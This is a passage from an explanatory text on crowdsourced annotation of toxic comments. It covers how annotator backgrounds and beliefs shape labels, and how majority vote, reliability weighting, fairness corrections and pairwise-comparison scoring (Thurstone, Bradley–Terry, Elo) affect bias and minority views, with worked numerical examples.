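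Now suppose the dataset's makers recruit 90% of their annotators from group A. A balanced pool would have an average of 0. The new pool's average is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.1) = 0.08

If the target is the average of a population split evenly between the groups, this shift is a shared bias, which adding annotators does not remove. With five annotators, the random error of an average is about 0.45, large enough to hide a shift of 0.08. The two are equal with 156 annotators, and with 1,000 the random error falls to 0.03. However, if 90% of the forum's users are from group A, the balanced pool is biased instead.

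A shift of 0.08 doesn't change the label of most comments, because their averages are well above or below the cutoff for "toxic", but it does change the label of a comment whose average was 0.05 below the cutoff. If the comments' averages also have a standard deviation of 1 and follow a bell curve, with the cutoff in the middle, about 3% of all labels change. If toxic comments are rare and the cutoff is two standard deviations above the middle, under 0.5% of labels change, but the number of comments labelled toxic rises by about a fifth. The shift would matter to a platform that deletes every comment labelled toxic, but not to a researcher who only wants to rank comments by toxicity, provided that the groups differ by the same amount on every comment.

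Wang and colleagues make the same point about models that predict judgements. They treat a judgement as the sum of how people in general see the item, how the annotator's demographic profile shifts that view, and an individual remainder. Averaging *n* judgements divides the variance of the remainder by *n* but does not shrink the demographic part in the same way. A model that predicts the demographic part slightly better may therefore look no better on individual answers but clearly better on averages.

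Their results fit this account. They gave nine language models either the text alone or the text and the annotator's profile, and in one version they also told the models to reason about how the profile might matter. On individual judgements, accuracy was 58.7% without profiles and 58.8% with profiles and reasoning. When they compared the average prediction for each item with the annotators' average, the mean squared error fell from 0.191 to 0.128.

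Some of this improvement may not come from knowledge of groups. A model that sees only the text gets the same input for every annotator, so the average of its yes-or-no answers tends to be close to 0 or 1. Profiles make the answers vary, and this can bring the average closer to a divided human vote even if the variation doesn't reflect how groups actually differ. Shuffling the profiles, as Cai and Zafarani did, is a way to separate the two effects.

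### Comments that divide groups

An average difference of 0.2 standard deviations may not be spread evenly across comments. The groups might agree on four fifths of them and differ by a full standard deviation on the rest. Recruiting 90% of annotators from one group, rather than 50%, would then leave most comments' average ratings unchanged but shift those of the disputed comments by 0.4 standard deviations. Differences can also cancel out. In Sap and colleagues' study, conservatives rated posts hostile to Black people as less offensive than liberals did (a correlation of −0.37), but rated posts with swearing as more offensive (0.17). Averaging over both kinds of post would partly hide these differences.

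Maurer and colleagues looked at whether annotators with different traits responded differently to the wording of a text. In POPQUORN, no trait had an effect on its own, but two had an effect in combination with a feature of the text. Hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators', and men and women responded differently to comments that named people. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, annotators' political ideology changed how they responded to words expressing surprise, and their education changed how they responded to hedges such as "maybe". The effect of age also depended on ideology. Among conservatives, older annotators gave lower ratings than younger ones, but among liberals they gave higher ratings.

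Some of these patterns are probably accidents of the data. One result linked Hindu annotators to lower ratings of texts with unusual spellings or non-Latin characters. Maurer and colleagues inspected the texts and found that the comments with the most such features happened to have more Hindu annotators, who tended not to find them hateful. To test how well their results would repeat in D3CODE, which has about 32 annotators per comment, they split its 4,309 annotators at random into two halves and analysed each separately. About half of the effects appeared in both. An effect found in one pool of annotators may therefore not appear in another, even if the second has the same mix of people and judges the same comments.

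Saakyan and colleagues estimated how many items divide people from different parts of the world. They sorted countries into four groups by whether their people hold more traditional or more secular values, and whether they value security or self-expression more. They counted an item as culturally sensitive if a majority in exactly one group would probably call it unsafe. In four of the datasets, between 11% and 14% of items met this definition, and in a fifth only 3% did. One culturally sensitive item was a comment that called something disgusting and asked when the Catholic Church would "wise up". Among annotators from countries that put more weight on self-expression, all five from traditional countries found it offensive and none of the eight from secular countries did.

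The true proportion is probably lower, because chance also produces such splits. A group could count with as few as three annotators on an item. Suppose two groups do not differ, and 40% of people in each find a comment unsafe. If five people from each group rate it, the comment will meet the definition about 27% of the time. When Saakyan and colleagues required a probability above 70% instead of 50%, the overall proportion fell to about 3%. But 3% of a large dataset can still be thousands of comments, and annotators drawn from one part of the world would label many of them safe with little sign of disagreement.

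Nobody can reliably predict from the text and a person's background which comments these will be. Wang and colleagues tested whether models could predict when a group would react to a particular comment more or less strongly than it usually does. The best versions beat chance at predicting the direction by less than four percentage points.

### Beliefs and experience

If stable differences between people are large and demographics explain little of them, something else about the annotators must matter. Sap and colleagues used questionnaires to measure seven attitudes, including support for free speech, empathy and beliefs about race. The scale for racist beliefs covered resentment of racial minorities and denial that racial inequality exists. Annotators who scored higher on it rated posts hostile to Black people as less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. Squaring the correlation shows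 that these beliefs explained 26% of the variation, compared with about 2.5% for gender and about 1% for race in the same study.

The 26% can fairly be compared with the figures for race and gender, which are based on the same averages, but not with the small percentages for single ratings. Sap and colleagues averaged each person's ratings over five posts, which removes much of the random error. The questionnaire also comes close to asking about the posts. In one of the five, the writer claimed that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal", and a person who denies racial inequality in a questionnaire is unlikely to object to that.

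In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six annotators per post. This time the analysis included a term for each annotator. Annotators with more racist beliefs again gave hostile posts lower ratings. Sap and colleagues did not report a significant association with annotators' race or gender for those posts.

A pool of annotators can therefore match a population in age, sex and race but differ from it in the beliefs that affect the labels. In Sap and colleagues' first study, 59% of the annotators were liberal and 29% conservative. Quotas for sex and race would not necessarily have corrected this imbalance, but asking annotators about their politics would have revealed it.

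Attitudes also had the most consistent effects in the other two datasets that Maurer and colleagues analysed. In D3CODE, the only trait with an effect of its own in both halves of the pool was how important people considered protecting others from harm. The fourth dataset, which Kumar and others published in 2021, contains social media comments rated for toxicity. Maurer and colleagues analysed three samples from it separately, and only two annotator characteristics had effects of their own in all three: whether people thought the comment should be removed, and whether they were personally fine with seeing it. These are unlikely to be causes of a toxicity rating, because someone who wants a comment removed has already judged it. The result mainly shows that people answer related questions consistently.

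People's experiences are harder to measure with a few questions. Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, used what people had written about themselves on a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The data contain 212,000 verdicts by 13,000 people and 3.6 million other comments by them. The researchers sorted personal statements into demographics, experiences, attitudes and relationships, and tested which kinds helped a model predict a person's verdicts. The model did best with comments that the researchers had not filtered by kind.

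The model predicted 71.4% of verdicts correctly when given five of a person's comments chosen for their similarity to the conflict, and 67.1% when the five were chosen at random. About 70% of all verdicts were that the person being judged had done nothing wrong, so a model that always gave this answer would have done almost as well as the one given similar comments. Knowing what somebody has said about similar conflicts helps somewhat, but it leaves most of the disagreement between individuals unexplained.

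## What majority vote does to error, bias and minority views

An annotator's background explains only a small part of how they judge a comment, so a dataset's makers can't remove disagreement by choosing a different mix of people. They still have to turn conflicting answers into one label, and most take a majority vote. The main argument for doing so comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician who worked out in 1785 how likely a jury is to reach the right verdict.

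### The case for voting

*Condorcet's jury theorem* concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that every member has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that members make mistakes independently. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

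Suppose that annotators look at blurred photographs and each of them correctly says whether there is a horse 70% of the time. A majority of three is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If annotators choose between two labels and each is independently right 70% of the time, a majority of five is right 84% of the time, a majority of eleven 92%, and a majority of 101 more than 99.9%. Voting corrects occasional slips even more reliably. If each annotator clicks the wrong button for 5% of photographs, a majority of five gives the wrong label for only about 0.1%.

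Each vote is like a toss of a coin that lands on the right answer 70% of the time. The share of correct votes varies a lot in a small group but stays close to 70% in a large one, and any share above 50% produces the right label. This is a good reason to use majority vote for pictures of horses, but all of Condorcet's assumptions are doubtful for toxic comments.

### No correct answer, or the same mistake

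According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, Condorcet's jury theorem applies only to decisions that are correct or incorrect by some standard outside the vote. A toxicity label has no such standard unless the dataset's makers choose one, such as the label that most users of a forum would give. An annotator drawn at random from those users would then, by definition, be right more often than not, and the theorem would mean only that polling more users identifies the majority opinion more reliably.

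However, each labeller's chance of being right may be barely above one half. If 52% of users find a comment toxic, a panel of five random users will label it toxic by majority vote 54% of the time, and a panel of 101 only 66% of the time.

Annotators who never speak to each other may still not judge independently, because the same influences can lead them to the same mistakes. The Encyclopedia's examples of these influences include shared evidence, language, concepts, and working conditions such as noise or heat. Annotators may all follow the same guidelines and see a comment without the conversation around it, so if one misunderstands the comment, the others probably do too.

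Suppose annotators label 90% of comments with 80% accuracy. The other 10% are sarcastic in a way that the guidelines don't mention, and annotators label only about 30% of these correctly. Their average accuracy is 75%. If their mistakes were independent, a majority vote of eleven annotators would be right 97% of the time. Instead, it is right on about 99% of the ordinary comments and 8% of the sarcastic ones. That is about 90% overall, and adding more annotators won't improve it. Voting makes the labels on the sarcastic comments worse. A single annotator gets 30% of them right, while a majority vote of five gets 16% and a vote of eleven gets 8%.

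The example also violates the assumption that people do better than a coin toss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between this assumption and independence. If we separate the ordinary comments from the sarcastic ones, votes within each group can be independent, but people are usually wrong about the sarcastic comments. If we group all the comments together, people are usually right, but their mistakes are no longer independent.

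### How voting changes a gap between two kinds of comment

A shared bias may affect some comments more than others. Suppose annotators label many equally hostile comments, some of which mention a religious group. Each annotator labels a comment "toxic" with probability 0.6 if it mentions the group and 0.5 if it doesn't. The difference of 0.10 is a shared bias, because the comments are equally hostile.

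With three votes per comment, the majority still labels 50% of the plain comments toxic, because each vote is equally likely to be "toxic" or "not toxic". For comments that mention the group, the share labelled toxic rises from 60% to 64.8%, so the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.148. The first row below extends the calculation to larger panels, and the other rows start from the same gap of 0.10 at higher probabilities.

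| One annotator's chance of saying "toxic" (plain comments, comments that mention the group) | Gap with 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 11 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.100 | 0.148 | 0.183 | 0.253 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.100 | 0.136 | 0.154 | 0.168 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.076 | 0.049 | 0.011 | 0.00 |

Voting enlarges the gap near one half and shrinks it near the extremes because one person's vote decides the label only when the others are tied. In a panel of five, the other four split two against two about 37% of the time if each says "toxic" with probability 0.55, halfway between 0.5 and 0.6. Each of the five is 0.10 more likely to say "toxic" when a comment mentions the group, so the gap in the final labels is about

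5 × 0.37 × 0.10 ≈ 0.18

At 0.85, halfway between 0.8 and 0.9, the other four tie only about 10% of the time, because they usually agree that the comment is toxic. The same calculation then gives a gap of 5 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.05 after the vote. With five votes, majority vote widens small gaps between probabilities if they lie between about 0.24 and 0.76, and narrows them outside that range.

Keeping the fraction of annotators who said "toxic", as Wulczyn and colleagues did, would leave the gap at 0.10 on average for any number of annotators. The bias comes from the annotators, but voting changes how much of it ends up in the labels.

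The effect on a whole dataset depends on how many of its comments are disputed. If the comments were spread evenly over all probabilities from 0 to 1, the gap's growth in the middle would almost exactly cancel its shrinkage at the ends. If most comments are plainly harmless, voting may shrink the overall gap while enlarging it among the disputed comments. The disputed comments may matter most to a moderator, because the others are easy to decide.

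### How large the gap can become

Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, derived a general limit on this gap. They compare how often two kinds of item get a positive label, such as "toxic", and allow annotators to differ in how biased they are. If the annotators vote independently, then

majority's gap ≤ 0.4688 × (sum of the annotators' gaps) ÷ √*V*

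where *V* measures how unpredictable the votes are. For each kind of item, it adds up *p* × (1 − *p*) over all annotators, where *p* is an annotator's chance of giving the positive label, and the formula uses the smaller of the two totals. (The proof leaves one annotator out of this total, so the published formula can be slightly too low for very small panels.)

In the example with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the five annotators' gaps add up to 0.5, and *V* is 5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 1.2. The limit is therefore 0.214, not far above the actual gap of 0.183. If every annotator has the same gap, the sum of the gaps grows in proportion to the number of annotators, while √*V* grows with the square root of that number. The limit therefore also grows with the square root, so quadrupling the number of annotators doubles the limit.

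Singer and colleagues conclude that in small crowds majority vote is "a bias accumulator rather than a filter". Their limit alone doesn't prove this, because it shows only how large the gap could be. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 and five votes, the limit is 0.35, but the actual gap is 0.05, half the gap a single annotator would produce. The formula also adds up the sizes of the annotators' gaps and ignores their direction, so the limit grows just as fast when half the annotators are biased one way and half the other, even though those biases may cancel out. The direct calculation does show that voting enlarges a shared bias, but only on disputed items.

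They also report a simulation in which majority vote enlarged the gap when there were fewer than 15 annotators. In their description, half the items of each kind have a positive true label, and each annotator is equally accurate on positive and negative items. Such an annotator labels half the items of each kind positive, so individual annotators have no bias for voting to enlarge. Any gap in the results must come from chance or from ties, which the voting rule counts as positive. Ties are more common for the kind of item that annotators judge less accurately.

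Another of their results seems to suggest the opposite. If the annotators are competent enough, the gap in the majority labels approaches the *true gap* exponentially fast as the number of annotators grows. The true gap is the difference between the two kinds of item in how often the correct label is positive. To be competent enough, the annotators in a large pool must be right more than half the time on average, for each kind of item. Suppose some annotators are good and the rest are always wrong. If the good ones are right 90% of the time, they must make up more than 56% of the pool, and if they are right only 60% of the time, more than 83%.

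The second row of the table shows how both results can be true. Suppose all the comments are toxic, so the true gap is zero. Annotators correctly label 60% of the plain comments and 70% of those that mention the group. As the number of votes rises to eleven, the majority gets better at recognising both kinds, but improves faster on the comments that mention the group, so the gap grows to 0.168. With 101 votes, the majority is almost always right about both, and the gap nearly disappears. Most datasets have only a few votes per item, so they are usually in the range where adding votes widens the gap.

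In the first row, the gap keeps growing towards 0.5. The result about competent annotators does not apply there, because the annotators in that row are right about only half of the plain comments, whichever label is correct.

Even accurate labels may leave a gap in the rate of positive labels, because one kind of item may really be positive more often. For cases where this gap is unacceptable, Singer and colleagues propose a correction called FairCrowd. When applied to majority vote, it changes the share of votes that each kind of item needs for a positive label until the gap falls below a chosen limit. This usually reduces accuracy somewhat, but it had little effect in one test where annotators had predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. For toxicity labels, the correction makes sense if comments that mention a religious group are toxic as often as other comments. If they really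 are toxic more often, forcing the rates to match creates new errors.

### Groups that lose the vote

Voting affects minority views even if every annotator is careful and unbiased. Suppose a fifth of the pool belongs to one group and each comment goes to five annotators at random. The group has no members in 33% of panels and one or two in another 61%, too few to win a vote alone. It has a majority in only 6%, so a comment that all its members find toxic and nobody else does has a 6% chance of being labelled toxic.

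Larger panels are more likely to include someone from the group but less likely to give it a majority. With eleven people on each panel, 91% of panels include at least one member of the group, but only 1% have a majority from it.

Real groups are rarely so united. Suppose 70% of the group and 40% of everyone else would call a comment toxic, which makes 46% of the whole pool. A random panel of five would then label the comment toxic by majority vote 43% of the time, while a panel of five drawn only from the group would do so 84% of the time.

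Whether it is a mistake for a minority to lose the vote depends on what the label is supposed to record. If it should record what most people think, the minority should lose. If it should record the share of people who object, the fraction of votes is a much better label, because on average it gives the minority its proper weight. If the dataset's makers want to know how the minority group in particular sees a comment, a vote of the whole pool is the wrong way to find out. Unlike an individual with unusual opinions, the group's members lose repeatedly on the same kind of comment, so a dataset of majority labels may contain almost no trace of their view.

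Prabhakaran and colleagues looked for this effect in three existing datasets by comparing each annotator's answers with the majority label. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In a dataset of 58,011 texts labelled for emotions, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 for disgust. For joy, agreement with the majority varied much less between annotators. In a dataset of texts labelled as positive or negative, about a third of the 1,481 annotators agreed poorly with the majority.

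Kappa can be low even when annotators rarely disagree. Annotators could choose from 28 emotions, so disgust is probably rare. Suppose the majority finds disgust in 10 of 1,000 texts, and one annotator finds it in 20, including four of those 10. They agree on 978 texts, but kappa is only 0.26 because both say "no disgust" so often that most of this agreement would arise by chance. The annotator and the majority still disagree about most of the texts in which either found disgust, and those are the texts that matter for training a model to recognise it.

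The dataset on positive and negative texts also recorded the annotators' backgrounds. Average kappa with the majority was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators. The gap is about a fifth of a standard deviation, similar to the average differences between groups in other studies. The reported p-value was 0.03, but the test seems to have used about 2,390 data points, although the dataset had only 1,481 annotators. If it counted some people more than once, the evidence is weaker than it appears. Men and women did not differ significantly, and neither did conservatives, moderates and liberals.

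In their review, Munir and colleagues make the much stronger claim that majority vote typically produces a Western, White and male perspective. That may be true where the annotators are mostly Western, White and male. Prabhakaran and colleagues' results modestly support the claim about race but don't support the one about gender.

### Dissent that the majority overlooks

Outvoted annotators may also have noticed something that the others missed. Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) tested this in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, using two collections of social media posts labelled for sexism. They compared majority labels with *minority aggregation*, which gives each post the label that the fewest annotators chose. "Minority" here means the annotators outnumbered on a particular post, not a social group.

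In EDOS, one of the collections, three annotators judged each post and could choose from 11 kinds of sexism. Pandya and colleagues considered five of these hard to spot: threats, dehumanisation, backhanded compliments, condescending advice and support for mistreating a particular woman. These five made up 10.88% of the labels under majority vote, 12.02% of an expert's labels and 26.13% of the labels under minority aggregation. In one post, the writer joked that a woman who had driven into a garage door would be good at stunt work. The majority labelled this a "descriptive attack" and the minority a "backhanded compliment".

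The method itself causes part of the increase. Minority aggregation chooses the least common answer, so it favours rare labels even when people pick them by accident. If three annotators each wrongly pick a label for 2% of posts, at least one will pick it for about 6%, and minority aggregation will use it for nearly all of those. The size of the increase is also uncertain. Support for mistreating a particular woman rose from 1.8% to 5.4% in this comparison, but only from 2.8% to 3.9% in the posts that Pandya and colleagues used to test their models.

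They therefore had an expert examine 100 disputed posts from each collection and count a dissenting label as valid if there was a sensible reason for it. In EDOS, 76% of the disagreements were valid, and in the other collection 69% were. The rest were noise, such as a label that had no connection to the post. The language model GPT-3.5 was given the same question and gave the same answer as the expert on 87% of posts.

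These percentages probably overstate how often annotators perceived a post differently, because finding a sensible reason for a label is easier than showing that the annotator had it in mind. Many of the valid disagreements in EDOS also arose because annotators had to choose one label for posts that fitted several, such as a post that contained both a slur and a threat. Letting them choose more than one label would have preserved both answers without changing the voting.

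Even so, roughly a quarter to a third of the disagreements were noise. This is the best reply to critics of majority vote, because a rule that protects every dissenting label also protects the mistaken ones. If five annotators each independently mark a harmless comment as toxic by mistake 5% of the time, a rule that accepts a single objection will mislabel 23% of harmless comments, compared with 0.1% under majority vote. A platform that wants to catch every threat might accept that error rate, but most would not. Pandya and colleagues themselves recommend choosing the rule according to the task, and cleaning noisy data before using minority labels.

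### Telling a mistake from a disagreement

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to find out why individual annotators dissent. They used DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each judged whether the chatbot's response was safe in the same 350 conversations, giving 43,050 judgements. Safety experts had also labelled every conversation.

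The researchers listed features a conversation might have, such as a false claim presented as fact or a chatbot that changes the subject, and had a language model record which ones each conversation contained. For each annotator, they then searched for simple rules that reproduced that person's judgements, for instance that a conversation is unsafe if it contains both of those features. They compared each annotator's rules with rules that reproduced the experts' labels.

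Some annotators had misunderstood the task. They marked a conversation as unsafe if the user had written something harmful, even when the chatbot had responded well. Where the instructions left room for interpretation, others thought that a chatbot should reject a harmful remark instead of changing the subject, or that it should not ask friendly follow-up questions about it. The experts had labelled these responses safe, but the dissenters' view was reasonable. Values also seemed to differ between groups. When a chatbot responded to a claim that the Earth is flat by changing the subject to Mount Everest, millennials tended to call the response unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it.

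Each cause of disagreement needs a different remedy. If annotators misread the task, the dataset's makers can explain it better. If the instructions don't cover changing the subject, the makers can add a rule. If annotators hold different values, someone has to decide whose values the label should represent. Majority vote treats all three cases alike, and it will produce the wrong label if most annotators misread the task.

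Oesterling and colleagues also looked for views that majority vote would erase. For most demographic groups, they found rules that identified conversations the group's majority considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. The rules explained these disagreements better for smaller groups than for the largest ones, whose members had more influence on the overall majority.

Some of these disagreements would exist even if groups did not differ. If 48% of all people find a conversation unsafe, a random group of 25 will have a majority for "unsafe" about 42% of the time. The analysis also misses groups that found a response acceptable when the overall majority did not, because its rules can only make a conversation's rating less safe. The researchers had tested the accuracy of their method mainly on language models acting as annotators, which may be more consistent than people. In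 those tests, the simple rules reproduced between 71% and 83% of the labels.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

A more common way to deal with carelessness is to give reliable annotators more influence. Dawid and Skene's method from 1979 does this without any correct labels to start with:

1. Take the majority label of each comment as a first guess.
2. Count how often each annotator says "toxic" for comments currently labelled toxic, and how often for the others.
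3. Use these rates to work out again how likely each comment is to be toxic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

In step 3, each vote multiplies the odds that a comment is toxic. If an annotator says "toxic" for 90% of toxic comments and 10% of harmless ones, their "toxic" vote multiplies the odds by 90 ÷ 10 = 9. For someone with rates of 60% and 40%, the factor is only 1.5. One vote from the first annotator outweighs five opposing votes from people like the second, because 1.5⁵ is about 7.6. Someone who clicks at random has a factor of 1, so their vote doesn't change the odds.

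The method can also correct for annotators who use the label "toxic" more or less readily than others. Suppose a strict annotator applies it to 95% of toxic comments and 40% of harmless ones. A "toxic" label from this person multiplies the odds that a comment is toxic by only 2.4, but a "not toxic" label divides them by 12, because this person rarely gives that label to a toxic comment.

Reliability estimates need enough data for each annotator. Singer and colleagues found that majority vote did better than weighting votes by each annotator's reliability, calculated from the correct labels, on a set of online comments from Jigsaw with a median of four labels per comment. They attribute this to the annotators being highly reliable and many of them having judged few comments.

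The method assumes that each item has one correct label and that annotators make their mistakes independently. If most annotators share a bias, the first estimate of the labels contains it, and annotators without the bias seem unreliable. So do annotators with a minority view. Suppose members of the larger group match the estimated labels 95% of the time, and members of the smaller group only 80% of the time because they see certain comments differently. A vote from the larger group then multiplies the odds of its label by 19, and a vote from the smaller group by 4. If three people from the smaller group disagree with two from the larger one, the two prevail because 19² (361) is greater than 4³ (64), although the three would have won a majority vote.

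Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated 150 annotators, 80% from one group and 20% from another. Each of 500 items received five labels. The groups had opposite opinions about some items, and some annotators answered at random part of the time. As the share of disputed items grew, majority vote and four more sophisticated methods, including Dawid and Skene's, still recovered the larger group's opinions but got the smaller group's wrong more often. One of the four, MACE, estimates how often each annotator answers without regard to the item. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.58 with the true figures, so dataset makers who relied on it could mistake careful annotators for careless ones.

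NUTMEG, the method that Ivey and colleagues propose, estimates a separate correct label for each group, so annotators lose influence only when they disagree with their own group. In the simulation, it recovered most of both groups' opinions, and its reliability estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values. The method still needs enough annotators from the smaller group. When that group made up 30% of the annotators, five labels per item were enough to recover its opinion 92% of the time, but when it made up only 10%, even 15 labels per item were too few to reach 92%.

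The simulation also favours NUTMEG, because everyone in a simulated group has the same opinion unless they are answering at random. Real annotators from the same demographic group agree only slightly more often than those from different groups, so NUTMEG would treat much honest disagreement within a group as carelessness. Ivey and colleagues suggest grouping annotators by how they label instead, which might match their opinions better than grouping by age or race, but they have not tested this.

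## How pairwise comparisons are turned into scores

Weighting votes can correct for an annotator who labels comments "toxic" too readily, but only after that person has judged many comments. Pairwise comparisons are meant to keep each annotator's own threshold for calling a comment toxic out of the data from the first answer.

### What a comparison removes

Suppose three annotators read the same three comments, and all perceive their toxicity as 1, 2 and 3 in strength. The annotators differ only in their thresholds for calling a comment toxic.

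| Annotator's threshold | Comment of strength 1 | Comment of strength 2 | Comment of strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic |
| 1.5 | Not toxic | Toxic | Toxic |
| 2.5 | Not toxic | Not toxic | Toxic |

The three annotators disagree about two of the three comments, although they all perceive each comment the same way. The majority label of the middle comment depends on who is on the panel. If a second person with a threshold of 2.5 replaced the annotator with a threshold of 0.5, the label would change from "toxic" to "not toxic". But when asked which of two comments is more toxic, all three annotators give the same answer for every pair.

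Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, a guide to using comparisons in school examinations, sets out the algebra, which goes back to a 1978 paper by Andrich. An annotator's impression of comment A is the comment's strength, minus the annotator's severity, plus a random error. The impression of comment B has the same form. Subtracting one from the other gives

difference in impressions = strength of A − strength of B + difference between the random errors

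An annotator's severity cancels out when they choose between two items, before anyone analyses the data. Bramley and Oates (2010), in *Rank ordering and paired comparisons*, give an example from marking. A severe examiner might think two essays both deserve a B, and a lenient one might think both deserve an A, but they may still agree about which essay is better.

### What it does not remove

An annotator's severity cancels out of a comparison only if it is the same for both comments. Someone who is strict about contempt but relaxed about swearing has no single level of severity to cancel. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) describes such differences with weights. Each annotator gives a weight to every feature of a comment, and the toxicity they perceive is the weighted sum of those features.

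Suppose one comment swears at length about a late bus and is slightly rude to the driver, so it scores 3 for swearing and 1 for contempt. A second comment politely claims that poor people are too stupid to vote, so it scores 0 for swearing and 3 for contempt. An annotator who gives swearing a weight of 0.8 and contempt a weight of 0.6 perceives toxicity of 3.0 in the first comment and 1.8 in the second. An annotator who ignores swearing and gives contempt a weight of 1 perceives 1 in the first and 3 in the second. Asking the two annotators to compare the comments doesn't remove their disagreement, because they mean different things by "toxic" and so rank the comments in opposite orders.

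Narimanzadeh and colleagues accept that neither voting nor pairwise comparison removes a bias that most annotators share. For example, if most annotators perceive a comment as more toxic because it mentions a religious group, they will choose it as the more toxic of two comments even in some cases where the other is worse.

Bramley writes that the exercise's validity depends on judges sharing, to some extent, one conception of what makes one piece of work better than another. He recommends checking this afterwards by counting how often each judge's choices contradict the final scores. A judge whose choices often contradict them may have a different conception from the others, or may just be careless.

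### From choices to distances

Annotators' disagreements indicate how much more toxic one comment is than another. A comment that annotators judge more toxic in 95% of comparisons with another is probably much more toxic, while one they choose 55% of the time is probably only slightly more so. If annotators always agreed, their answers would rank the comments but wouldn't show how far apart they are.

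The American psychologist Louis Thurstone turned this idea into a measurement method in 1927. He assumed that an item makes a somewhat different impression each time someone encounters it, and that the impressions follow a bell curve around a typical value. Whichever item makes the stronger impression on that occasion wins the comparison. If the impressions of two items vary independently, then

chance that A beats B = Φ((*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>) ÷ √(σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>²))

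where *s* is an item's typical value, σ is the standard deviation of its impressions, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. In practice, researchers usually assume that σ is the same for every item and take the whole square root as their unit. An item that wins 84% of comparisons with another is then one unit above it, and one that wins 98% is about two units above.

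The assumption of equal spread is doubtful for comments. A plain insult probably affects everyone in much the same way, while a sarcastic remark may seem vicious to one reader and harmless to another. Thurstone expected unequal spreads for complex things such as English compositions. As Bramley notes, Thurstone thought the simplified version suitable for "rather coarse scaling", although he seems to have used it more than any other version.

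The *Bradley–Terry model*, published in 1952, replaces the bell curve with a logistic curve, which is easier to work with:

chance that A beats B = *e*<sup>*s*<sub>A</sub></sup> ÷ (*e*<sup>*s*<sub>A</sub></sup> + *e*<sup>*s*<sub>B</sub></sup>)

The difference between A's score and B's is the logarithm of the odds that A beats B. The two curves are nearly identical once one is rescaled, so the choice between them rarely matters.

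The difference between two comments' scores determines the odds that one beats the other, so the model can predict the result for two comments that nobody has compared. If comment A beats comment C at odds of 4 to 1, and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A should beat B at 4 ÷ 2, or 2 to 1. Researchers can test this prediction by having annotators compare A and B directly.

A program estimates the scores by finding the values that make the observed choices most probable. With these values, the model predicts as many wins for each comment as it actually had. A comment's score therefore depends on its opponents as well as its wins. A comment that wins half its comparisons against vicious insults scores much higher than one that wins half against mild grumbling.

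### Elo ratings

The *Elo rating*, named after the chess player and physicist Arpad Elo, is a way to estimate the same kind of score one comparison at a time. All items start with the same rating. Before each comparison, the current ratings give A's chance of winning:

*E*<sub>A</sub> = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>) ÷ 400</sup>)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, chosen so that a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. (Narimanzadeh and colleagues print the formula with the two ratings swapped, which would make the weaker item the favourite.) After the comparison, A's new rating is

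*R*<sub>A</sub> + *K* × (*S*<sub>A</sub> − *E*<sub>A</sub>)

where *S*<sub>A</sub> is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and *K* is the step size, the most that a rating can change at once.

Suppose comment A has a rating of 100, comment B has 0, and *K* is 32. A's chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>−0.25</sup>), or about 64%. If A loses, its rating changes by 32 × (0 − 0.64), falling about 20.5 points to 79.5, and B's rises by the same amount to 20.5. If A wins, it gains only about 11.5 points, because it was already more likely to win. With a larger *K*, ratings get close to the right level sooner but then fluctuate more. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports that chess conventionally uses a *K* of 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices.

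Elo ratings depend on the order in which a program processes the comparisons. Suppose two comments, A and B, start with equal ratings and each wins five of their ten comparisons. If A's five wins come first, A ends up 50 points behind B, which amounts to a prediction that B will win 57% of the time. If B's wins come first, A ends up 50 points ahead. Depending on order is reasonable for chess players, because recent games are better evidence of their current strength. A comment doesn't change between comparisons, so the order shouldn't affect its rating.

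Boubdir and colleagues tested this on language models, which developers often rank with Elo ratings. They simulated 1,000 comparisons between two models and reshuffled the same results many times. When one model won at least 60% of the time, the ratings were stable. When the models were nearly equal, a single order often gave misleading ratings, but averages over 100 or more orders were stable. Averaging over orders can't remove the luck in the results themselves. If a model has a 51% chance of winning each comparison, it will lose more than half of 1,000 comparisons about a quarter of the time.

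Narimanzadeh and colleagues address the problem by running through all the comparisons repeatedly, in a new random order each time, until the ratings settle. *am-ELO* (2025) describes a more direct solution, which is to fit the ratings to all the comparisons at once, as programs normally do for the Bradley–Terry model. Elo's step-by-step updates are still convenient when comparisons keep arriving and the ratings must stay current.

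### Ties

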